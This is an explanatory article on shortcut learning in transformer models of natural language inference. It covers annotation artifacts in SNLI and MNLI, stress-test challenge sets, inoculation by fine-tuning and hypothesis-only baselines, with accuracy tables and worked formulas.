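# Shortcut learning in transformer models of natural language inference, and their robustness on adversarial test sets

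## The inference task and what counts as a shortcut

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. The task has long served as a test of language understanding because the label can depend on almost anything in a sentence's meaning, from word choice and grammar to tense and negation. Since 2018, transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, have scored high on the two main NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Part of that success comes from surface cues. For example, hypotheses containing the word "not" are labeled contradiction far more often than logic requires, and a model can use that pattern to predict the label without relating the two sentences.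 Researchers have therefore built adversarial test sets in which such cues point to the wrong label, and models with high scores on SNLI and MNLI have often failed on them.

### The three labels

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed their annotators an example that covers all three labels. The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

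- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs could be puppies and there could be a stick, but the caption settles neither.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

The instructions allowed annotators to use what they know about the world, so the standard is everyday judgment rather than formal proof. Contradiction also depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by tying each pair to a single photograph, which the annotators never saw.

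### How people wrote SNLI and MNLI

The SNLI dataset contains 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are existing captions from a photo collection, and about 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For each caption, a worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label without knowing which one the writer intended, and a label became official if it received at least three of the five votes, including the writer's. At least three people agreed on 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%.

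Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept this procedure for MNLI but used a wider range of text. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. Only five genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" test set from the other five.

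In both datasets, workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis, so it could shape their wording. SNLI's workers wrote some 230 hypotheses each on average, and MNLI's 387 annotators wrote over 1,100 each. Anyone writing that many is likely to reuse a few strategies. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified these strategies in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To write a contradiction, workers often negated something. For a neutral hypothesis they added a purpose or a cause, and for an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one or dropped a detail. Workers may have picked up some of this from the instructions. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most indicative of entailment in SNLI, and both ideas appear in the dog example above.

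Because of these habits, a hypothesis-only classifier, which receives no premise, beats chance by a wide margin. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) tried two alternatives to having workers write hypotheses. In both, a program proposed the sentence pairs and people only labelled them. Models trained on the resulting data generalised no better than models trained on hypotheses that workers had written.

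### From two sentences to a label

Most of the older results come from fine-tuned encoders, which are transformers that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly to fill in hidden words.

1. The program joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two.
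2. Each word or word fragment becomes a vector that encodes the fragment itself, its position and which sentence it belongs to. Every layer of the network updates each vector in the light of all the others, so the two sentences mix from the first layer on.
3. The final vector at the front marker (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) stands for the whole pair. A new output layer converts it into three scores, one for each label.
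4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the three results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.
5. The loss for the pair is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. Training nudges all the weights to lower the average loss. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times.

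The output layer adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to BERT-base's 110 million. With this layer, BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy on matched MNLI in 2018, and the larger BERT reached 86.7%, a record at the time. The only training signal is the correct label, with no information about why it is correct, so the network can learn any pattern that predicts the label.

A large language model (LLM) usually gets no such training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) give it the premise and hypothesis and ask, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" The prompt asks for a one-word answer. When they have access to the model's probabilities, they take the most probable of the three answer words. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) instead present the labels as options A, B and C and compare the letters' probabilities. The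 base models they tested did poorly with no solved examples in the prompt and much better with one, but hardly improved beyond about ten. Newer models can perform well without examples. In November 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured about 89% on MNLI for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 32B. RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, reached 87.8% with fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning and prompting expose a model to cues differently. A fine-tuned encoder is trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs from the same writers who produced the test set. A prompted LLM can learn those writers' habits only from its general training text, which may include copies of the datasets, or from examples in the prompt.

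### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on most training items but is not the rule the task's designers set out to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a rule that does well on new items from the same source as the training data but badly on items that differ systematically from that data. The table applies the paper's scheme to NLI.

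| What the model has learned | Training items | New items from the same source | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working rule | poor | poor | poor |
| The training items by heart | good | poor | poor |
| A shortcut | good | good | poor |
| The intended rule | good | good | good |

An ordinary test set covers only the middle column of results, where the shortcut and the intended rule look the same.

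A plain error does not come from a shortcut rule. A model may get one pair wrong because of a rare word or a missing fact, and the next pair right. When errors do come from a shortcut, someone who knows the rule can predict which items the model will get wrong and which label it will give. Some answers marked wrong are not clearly errors. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items on which Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in their study, disagreed with the official label, and found every one open to interpretation. In one item, the premise is that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexation is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral, as did 31 of 100 people.

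A model can also appear skilled by memorising test items and their answers from its training data. The risk is small for an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI, since no premise appears in both the training and the test set, but it is a serious possibility for an LLM trained on much of the web. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separate memorisation from shortcut use by what each predicts when words are removed from an item. If the model has memorised items, its accuracy should hold up best on those in its training text. If it relies on a shortcut, its accuracy should hold up best on items whose hypothesis contains words that reveal the label, whether or not those items were in its training text, and this advantage should disappear once those words are removed.

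The hardest distinction is between a shortcut and a legitimate cue. The word "animal" in a hypothesis predicts entailment partly because workers favoured it, but a dog is an animal, and a model ought to use that fact. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the workers' habits skew the mix of items without making any single item incorrect. Negation is similar. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts it with a director's name in a film review, which can be replaced without changing whether the review is favourable. A negation word is necessary for finding the label but not sufficient. The hypothesis "The shop is not open" contradicts the premise "The shop is open" but follows from "The shop has closed for the day." A model has to register the "not" in both cases, but it takes a shortcut if it predicts contradiction from "not" without using the premise. A test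 for the shortcut therefore has to keep the word fixed and change the other information that determines the right answer, because sensitivity to the word does not by itself show that a model is using a shortcut.

### Why training keeps a rule that is usually right

Suppose a rule applies to 2,000 of the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI and gives the right label for 90% of them. A model that assigns equal probability to the three labels has a loss of 1.10 per pair. A model that follows the rule, with 90% on the rule's label and 5% on each of the others, has an average loss of 0.39 on these pairs. Learning the real relation between the sentences could then reduce the loss on these pairs by at most 0.39. Since they make up half a percent of the data, the average loss over the whole training set would fall by at most about 0.002.

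This arithmetic explains a remark in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the paper that introduced the HANS challenge set: when a heuristic is often right, the loss function provides "little incentive" to learn anything more general. The form of the loss makes matters worse, because a pair's effect on the weights shrinks as the probability of its correct label approaches 1. The 1,800 pairs that fit the rule are also examples of real inference, but they teach the model very little once the rule handles them. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that the usual training method already favours simple functions.

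Each of the 200 exceptions has a strong effect on training, with a loss of about 3, but there are too few of them. This suggests adding more. Inoculation applies this idea by further training an already trained model on a small number of challenge examples.

### Building a challenge set

A challenge set is a test set, or a split of one, built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. One way to build such a set is to alter existing items to change the cue but not the correct label, for instance by adding a tautology to the hypothesis. This takes little work and keeps most of the original text. But it can produce sentences that nobody would write, and a model may then fail because the text is odd rather than because it relied on the cue.

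Templates give tighter control. A template is a sentence pattern with slots that a program fills from word lists. For example, a pattern that swaps subject and object can produce the premise "The senators mentioned the artist" and the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators." Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow from it. A program can generate thousands of such pairs with known labels. However, the pairs are repetitive, so a model that improves after training on them may have learned little beyond the pattern.

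People can also write items to make a particular model fail. According to Madaan and colleagues, each writer for Adversarial NLI (ANLI) received a premise and a target label and wrote a hypothesis that the model might get wrong. If the model got it wrong, other people checked the label. Later rounds repeated this against stronger models. The resulting items are far more varied than template text, but a failure on one does not show which rule caused it.

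Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test of this kind should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for most current models. If builders meet the last condition by keeping only examples that are hard for models, the score does not show how often a model would go wrong on ordinary text. The test also becomes dated, since a set that was hard for the models of 2019 may be easy for those of 2026.

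### Reading accuracy label by label

With three equally common labels, random guessing gives 33% accuracy. Always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.3% on SNLI and 36.5% on matched MNLI. Some challenge sets merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment. If SNLI's labels are merged this way, always choosing "non-entailment" gives 66%.

On a two-label test with 500 entailment items and 500 non-entailment items, a model that always outputs "entailment" scores 50% overall, about the same as a coin toss. But the coin toss scores about 50% on each label, while the model scores 100% on entailment and 0% on non-entailment. Scoring 0% where guessing would score about 50% is strong evidence of a systematic rule, which can't be seen in the overall score. McCoy and colleagues found very nearly this split on HANS.

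The same thing happens by accident. RTE is a small NLI dataset with two labels. Researchers had reported that a RoBERTa model trained on a version without nouns scored 47.3%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that this is exactly 131 out of 277, the share of one label in the test data, so the model had probably given the same answer every time. Their own three runs averaged 62.9%. LLMs are also prone to repeating one answer. When the two researchers removed the nouns from RTE items, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 99% of them.

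Chance level also affects the performance gap, which is accuracy on the original test set minus accuracy on the challenge set. A model that falls from 84.6% on MNLI to 50% on a balanced two-label set has a gap of about 35 points, but it has dropped from 51 points above chance to chance level.

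## Stress tests and inoculation by fine-tuning

A performance gap alone doesn't show why a model does worse on a challenge set. The training data may have lacked sentences of that kind, a dataset weakness that a few examples would fix. Or the model may be unable to learn the phenomenon even from examples, which is a model weakness. Inoculation tries to distinguish the two by fine-tuning the model on a small number of examples from the challenge set. It was first tried on the "stress tests", a group of challenge sets from 2018.

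### Six tests based on one model's mistakes

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from errors. They took 100 MNLI pairs that a leading model had labelled wrongly and sorted them by likely cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29 and negation for 13. Antonyms, numbers, long premises and bad grammar accounted for three to five each, and in 26 cases there was no obvious cause. The team then wrote programs that generate test pairs for six of these problems:

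- Word overlap: the hypothesis gains the words "and true is true". If the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", the hypothesis becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true."
- Negation: the hypothesis gains "and false is not true" instead, which brings in a "not" that changes nothing.
- Length mismatch: the hypothesis stays as it was, but the premise now ends with "and true is true" five times over.
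- Spelling errors: one word of the hypothesis has two neighbouring letters swapped, or one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "I have disobeyed your ordets."
- Numerical reasoning: the premise is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags", and the hypothesis, which follows from it, is that Tim has less than 750 pounds.
- Antonyms: the premise "I love the Cinderella story" gets the hypothesis "I hate the Cinderella story", a contradiction.

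The first four tests alter existing MNLI pairs and keep their labels. For the added phrases, Naik and colleagues justify this with propositional logic. "A and True" is equivalent to A, so adding a tautology to either sentence doesn't change the relation between them. Despite the odd wording, people's answers matched the official label on 91% of the overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, about the usual level of agreement for MNLI. The antonym labels are a little less reliable. At least two of three annotators called the pair a contradiction in 86 of 100 sampled cases, so a model could lose some points on that test without being wrong.

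The name "word overlap" is confusing, because the added words lower the overlap between the sentences. The test therefore penalizes models that treat hypothesis words missing from the premise as a sign of neutral. The errors fit that rule. For one of the six models in the study, wrong "neutral" answers made up 33% of errors on ordinary MNLI pairs and 85% on the overlap test. More surprisingly, the negation test also made wrong "neutral" answers more common, but not wrong "contradiction" answers. Naik and colleagues concluded that the extra words did more harm than the "not". A low score on the negation test is thus weak evidence that a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction.

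The model with the highest MNLI accuracy, 74.2%, scored 47.2% on the overlap test, 39.5% on negation and 15.1% on antonyms. All six models scored below the 33% expected from guessing on the numerical test. The two sentences in a numerical or antonym pair are nearly identical, and the models mostly labeled these pairs "entailment".

### A small dose and three outcomes

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) compares the trained model to a patient and the challenge examples to a pathogen. Its procedure has five steps.

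1. Train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set.
2. Draw a small sample of challenge examples that are not in the challenge test set. Liu and colleagues used samples of up to 1,000, and each larger sample contained the smaller ones.
3. Continue training the model on this sample. Stop when accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five passes.
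4. Repeat this with several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and keep the one that gives the best challenge accuracy.
5. Compare the new accuracy on both test sets with the old.

They distinguish three results, and allow that a real one may lie in between.

| | Original test | Challenge test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | stays high | rises to about the same level | dataset weakness: the original data lacked variety |
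| Outcome 2 | unchanged | unchanged | model weakness: the model cannot adapt |
| Outcome 3 | falls | may or may not rise | the two datasets conflict, for instance in their mix of labels |

Outcome 3 is the hardest to interpret, and later papers explain it differently. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) take it to mean that the challenge set does not properly represent the phenomenon. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) attributes it to overfitting on the added examples. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which reports this outcome for inference from tables, suggests that the new examples introduce ambiguities or contradictions.

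To compare doses, one needs the share of the performance gap that inoculation closes. Let *O* be accuracy on the original test before inoculation, *C* accuracy on the challenge test before it, and *C′* accuracy on the challenge test afterwards. Then

share closed = (*C′* − *C*) / (*O* − *C*).

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge test, a gap of 30 points. If it reaches 77% on the challenge test after fine-tuning on 100 challenge examples, it has closed 27/30, or 90%, of the gap. The formula uses the original-test accuracy from before inoculation. If inoculation moved both scores to 60%, the two scores would be equal, but the model would have closed only a third of the gap and lost 20 points on the original test. The share of the gap closed therefore has to be reported together with accuracy on the original test after inoculation.

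Inoculation by fine-tuning is different from inoculation prompting, a 2025 technique in which developers add a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the model shows less of that behaviour when the request is absent.

### What the dose repaired

Liu and colleagues inoculated two models they had trained on MNLI. ESIM reads each sentence with a recurrent network, which processes the words in order, and then matches words across the two sentences. The decomposable attention model is simpler and compares the sentences word by word. These earlier models are not transformers and were not pretrained on billions of words as BERT was, so the results may not hold for BERT.

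On the overlap and negation tests, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap after fine-tuning on only 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, and its MNLI accuracy stayed high. The decomposable attention model also recovered quickly. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained ESIM ten times and found average accuracies of 77.0% on mismatched MNLI, 58.0% on the overlap test and 51.6% on the negation test, so the gaps were about 19 and 25 points.

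On the spelling and length tests, however, neither model closed much of its gap or lost accuracy on MNLI, which is Outcome 2. Liu and colleagues suspected that ESIM did badly on misspellings because it represented text only as whole words. They built a version that also read the letters, but inoculation did not help this version any more than the original.

On the numerical test, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM, and 750 examples did so for the decomposable attention model, but both models became substantially worse on MNLI (Outcome 3).

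Part of that loss may come from step 4, because choosing the learning rate by challenge accuracy alone can favour a setting that overwrites what the model had already learned. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) uses a variant called lossless inoculation, which keeps the model with the best average over both datasets. This is a fairer test of whether one model can handle both.

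### Three rules for the numerical test

ESIM is unlikely to have learned to reason about quantities from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation in how the program had built the test. To make an entailment, the program changed a number in the premise and put "less than" or "more than" in front of it, as appropriate. It made neutral pairs by swapping the premise and hypothesis of entailment pairs, and contradictions by either changing a number without adding a phrase or adding a phrase without changing the number. As a result, a model can predict most of the labels from the position of "more than" or "less than".

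| Where the phrase appears | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 0 | 0 | 1,235 | contradiction |
| In the premise | 66 | 2,532 | 66 | neutral |
| Only in the hypothesis | 2,466 | 0 | 1,231 | entailment |

Three rules that follow the last column correctly label 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs, or 82%. (Liu and colleagues' appendix has premise and hypothesis the other way round. The arrangement here follows Naik and colleagues' construction, and an item reprinted in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), with "less than 6 hours" in an entailed hypothesis, agrees with it.)

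The three rules correctly label every neutral pair and 97% of the entailments, but only 49% of the contradictions. A fourth rule could handle nearly all the pairs they miss by checking whether the number after a phrase such as "less than" also occurs in the premise. The program that generated the pairs always changed the number when it made an entailment of this form, and never when it made such a contradiction. If the premise says 350 pounds, for example, "less than 750 pounds" is an entailment and "less than 350 pounds" is a contradiction. The program was not designed to make contradictions by changing the number in the wrong direction, as in "less than 250 pounds", so a model could get a nearly perfect score without working out which of two numbers is larger.

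The same rules may explain why MNLI accuracy fell. Few MNLI pairs contain either phrase, so a model that applied the first rule to all the others would label nearly every pair a contradiction. The way Liu and colleagues split the data also made the test easier. The dataset had no training set, so they drew their 1,000 training pairs from it at random and tested on the rest. Since each neutral pair is a reversed entailment pair, one version could be in the training sample and the other in the test set.

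*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* concludes that a challenge set probably covers one narrow aspect of a phenomenon if fine-tuning on a few of its examples closes the performance gap but worsens performance on the original task. That seems right for the numerical reasoning test. A low score on it before inoculation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed at arithmetic, since its errors may come from the high word overlap in every pair.

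### When the dose fails

Outcome 2 is supposed to reveal a fundamental weakness of the model. For spelling and length, the evidence is thinner than that.

One problem is the amount of fine-tuning. One hundred overlap examples repeat the same four added words, while 100 spelling examples contain up to 100 different misspellings. A thousand examples may be plenty for a fixed phrase but far too few for misspellings, which can affect any word. The stopping rule limits fine-tuning further, because a model whose MNLI accuracy never improves gets only about five passes over the sample. Showing that a model cannot learn to handle misspellings would require adding examples until the accuracy curve clearly flattened, with a sample well over 0.3% the size of the original training data.

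A more basic problem with the length test is that ESIM's accuracy on it was only 2.5 points below its MNLI accuracy before inoculation, as Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote. This gap is probably not noise, because it averaged 2.8 points in the ten runs by Zhou and colleagues, and the scores varied by only about 0.2 points from run to run. But closing 90% of it would raise accuracy by just over two points. Other models lost much more accuracy on the length test, including the best MNLI model in Naik and colleagues' study, which lost 26 points. Inoculating that model would have been much more informative.

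Comparing two models gives better evidence than inoculation does that spelling errors expose a model weakness. Naik and colleagues tested two recurrent models trained on MNLI. On misspelled text, one fell from 74.2% to 51.1%, while the other fell only from 70.2% to 65.0%. They suggest that the second model held up better because it averages over all the words in a sentence, which dilutes the effect of one misspelled word. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so the difference must lie in the models themselves or in how they were trained.

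Skewed labels can make the method useless. Every item in the antonym test is a contradiction, so an inoculated model could score 100% by always answering "contradiction", which would score only about a third on MNLI. This result would count as Outcome 3, but it would not measure how well the model handles antonyms, so Liu and colleagues left the test out of their main analysis.

### When the dose works

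Outcome 1 also needs careful interpretation. A model that recovers after fine-tuning on 100 examples of "and true is true" may have learned that tautologies add nothing to a sentence's meaning, or it may have learned only to ignore those four words.

Naik and colleagues had already retrained two of their models on a doubled MNLI training set, which included a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" added. A simple recurrent model, the BiLSTM, improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test and kept its 70.2% on MNLI, a clear Outcome 1 in the inoculation scheme. But when the researchers changed the added phrase to "green is not red", the retrained model scored 49.0%, so it had learned about only one phrase from hundreds of thousands of examples. The other model, though broadly similar, came close to Outcome 3. It dropped from 74.2% to 66.6% on MNLI and reached only 49.3% on the negation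 test.

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tested whether such training carries over to ordinary text. They collected MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain "not", "no", "any", "never" or "anything". The hard part of this natural test is the pairs that are not contradictions, where predicting contradiction from these words gives the wrong answer. They also extended the negation stress test with tautologies built from the other words. Their model, also recurrent, started at 38.7% on the hard part of the extended stress test and 45.7% on the hard part of the natural test.

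| Added training examples | Hard part, stress test | Hard part, natural MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| 500 with tautologies | 65.8% | 45.7% |
| 50,000 with tautologies | 68.4% | 47.1% |
| 20,000 natural exceptions, repeated | 40.2% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning on five hundred artificial examples almost fixed performance on the stress test but did nothing for natural sentences with the same words. Fine-tuning on repeated natural exceptions to the bias towards "contradiction" helped a little on natural text and hardly at all on the stress test. The tautology problem and the natural bias therefore seem to be largely separate failures, although the negation test was meant to use tautologies to expose that bias.

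Outcome 1 supports the modest claim that the failure was due to the dataset, in the sense that MNLI contains few if any sentences ending in "and true is true" and the models could learn to cope with them. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) examined the separate question of whether BERT learns more than the pattern in the fine-tuning examples.

### BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran all six tests on three fine-tuned encoders, the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. XLNet is a transformer with a different pretraining task from the other two. The last column gives scores for the best MNLI model from Naik and colleagues' study for comparison. Scores are percentages, from the matched version of a test where there is one.

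| Test | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 74.2 |
| Word overlap | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.2 |
| Negation | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 39.5 |
| Length mismatch | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 48.2 |
| Spelling errors | 79.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 | 51.1 |
| Antonyms | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 15.1 |
| Numerical reasoning | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 21.2 |

Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than recurrent models, though still fragile. The size of the difference depends on the recurrent model. Zhou and colleagues trained ESIM and BERT-large on the same data, ten times each. Between mismatched MNLI and the stress tests, ESIM lost 19 points on word overlap and BERT lost 22. Both lost 25 on negation and 3 on length, while on spelling ESIM lost 8 and BERT lost 7. BERT scored about ten points higher on MNLI and kept that lead on most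 of the tests, but its accuracy fell about as much as ESIM's. BERT improved more on antonyms, where average accuracy rose from 53% to 72%, and on numbers, where it rose from 21% to 50%.

The transformers' errors do not all fit the explanation that Naik and colleagues gave for the earlier models. On the two tautology tests, BERT and XLNet mostly mistook entailment for neutral, as they would if they took unfamiliar words as a sign of neutral. RoBERTa typically mistook neutral for entailment, which a drop in word overlap does not explain. Aspillaga and colleagues also varied the number of tautologies for XLNet. Adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose again with more repetitions and almost returned to its original level at five. Adding the phrase to the premise made little difference at any number. If XLNet had treated extra words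 as a sign of neutral, more repetitions should have lowered accuracy further. Repetition may have made the phrase easier to recognize as filler, but the experiment does not settle that.

On the numerical test, all three transformers scored well below the 82% that Liu and colleagues' three rules achieve. XLNet and RoBERTa had nearly equal overall scores but different biases. XLNet labelled 90% of the entailment pairs correctly and RoBERTa 89% of the neutral pairs, while neither reached 74% on its other two labels.

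Small differences on this test mean very little in any case. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which changes only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples, the numerical score of a single model could vary by about ten points. Scores on MNLI barely moved. The reason lies in how alike the test items are. Let *Xᵢ* be 1 if the model labels item *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. For a test with *N* items, the variance of the accuracy across training runs is

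Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) × [ Σ Var(*Xᵢ*) + 2 Σ Cov(*Xᵢ*, *Xⱼ*) ],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different items. If the items were independent, that sum would be zero and a large test would give a stable score. But a program made the numerical items from a few rules, so a small change in the model can flip thousands of answers together. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation on the numerical test was 3.8 points. Without the second sum it would have been 0.3. The one-point difference between RoBERTa and XLNet in the table is therefore no reason to prefer either.

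Chien and Kalita found that the BERT-type models and ESIM they tested had the same relative strengths and weaknesses across the stress-test categories. They took this as a sign that the tests are not targeted well enough to show how models differ.

### Later repairs

Aspillaga and colleagues did not inoculate their models, and the closest later experiments with transformers changed the whole training set instead of fine-tuning on a small number of challenge examples. In *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, Bhullar (2023) tested ELECTRA-small, a compact transformer, after training it on SNLI. When "and false is not true" was added to the end of each hypothesis, the model recognised only 7% of entailments, down from 90%. It labelled 54% of them neutral and 39% contradictions. The 39% figure suggests that "not" caused many of the errors, unlike in Naik and colleagues'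 experiments. Bhullar then retrained the model from scratch with a random tautology attached to every training example. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI stayed at 89%, but Bhullar does not report the retrained model's score on the tautology test, so it is unclear whether retraining fixed the problem.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) compares stress-test scores for RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset, with and without ANLI's human-written adversarial examples. Adding ANLI raised accuracy on the numerical test from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on matched antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. Accuracy barely changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and overlap (67.9% to 67.4%). Over 30% of the items that the researchers sampled from ANLI's first two rounds involve numbers, so RoBERTa had seen many new examples of numerical inference. People trying to fool a model have little reason to write the overlap test's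 "and true is true", so ANLI was unlikely to teach RoBERTa to ignore it.

This differs from inoculation because the added data is large and comes from a different source than the test. RoBERTa's gain on the numerical test is better evidence of a general improvement with numbers than ESIM's recovery was, because RoBERTa could not have learned the three rules from ANLI the way ESIM could from the stress test itself, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall. However, the test still contains its giveaway phrases, and RoBERTa's 80.6% is just below what the three rules achieve.

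*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) found that methods designed for one known bias could lower accuracy on other adversarial sets. Adding training pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped, a change not aimed at any particular test, improved stress-test scores. All these results come from models trained on NLI data, so they do not show how an LLM prompted without such training would handle the same distractions.

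## Labels guessed from the hypothesis alone

SNLI and MNLI contain unplanned cues in the wording of their hypotheses, unlike the stress tests, whose phrases came from a program. In 2018, two teams measured these cues with classifiers given only the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and two-word sequences in a text. It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses and 53.9% of those in matched MNLI, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent network on the same task and reached 69.0% and 55.5%.

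Poliak and colleagues also tried eight other datasets. On three of the five in which people had only judged ready-made pairs, the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that much of the problem comes from asking people to write hypotheses. But a high score does not always indicate a flaw. The classifier beat that baseline by 21 points on a dataset with hypotheses such as "The campaign was sentient", which is false whatever the premise is, because campaigns are not sentient.

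### Which words give the label away

| Label | Typical hypotheses in SNLI |
|---|---|
| Entailment | short, with words like "outdoors", "instrument" or "least" |
| Neutral | long, with words like "tall", "sad" or "because" |
| Contradiction | with words like "nobody", "no", "sleeping" or "cat" |

Many of these words reflect the workers' usual strategies. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" probably appears so often because many of the photos show dogs.

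The length of a hypothesis alone gives some information about its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, counting punctuation marks as words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

To find the telltale words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ].

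The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the logarithm of the label's frequency among hypotheses containing the word divided by its frequency among all hypotheses. It is zero if the word gives no information about the label. In Poliak and colleagues' counts, "sleeping" occurs in 108 SNLI hypotheses, and about 95 of them (88%) are contradictions. Since a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, the PMI is ln(0.88/(1/3)), or about 0.97.

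The plain formula has a weakness. "Opposing" occurs only five times, always in entailments, and gets a higher PMI than "sleeping", although five cases could easily be a coincidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count of a word with a label. For "sleeping", the share of contradictions becomes (95 + 100)/(108 + 300), or 48%. The table applies this to the published counts. (Their own list came from the much larger training set, so its values differ.)

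| Word | Label | Count | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 95 of 108 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 52 of 52 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| opposing | entailment | 5 of 5 | 1.10 | 0.03 |

No single word explains much of the 67%. None of the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier succeeds by combining many small cues.

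### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, whose labels fastText had guessed correctly, and "hard" items, whose labels it had not. They trained ordinary NLI models on the full training data, with both sentences, and compared their accuracy on the two parts. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, later repeated the comparison for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI items. DIIN, like ESIM, is a model from before transformers.

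| Model | Test data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | 92.6% | 71.3% | 21.3 |
| DIIN | SNLI | 93.4% | 72.7% | 20.7 |
| ESIM | matched MNLI | 86.2% | 59.3% | 26.9 |
| DIIN | matched MNLI | 87.6% | 64.1% | 23.5 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI sample | 98.9% | 83.1% | 15.8 |

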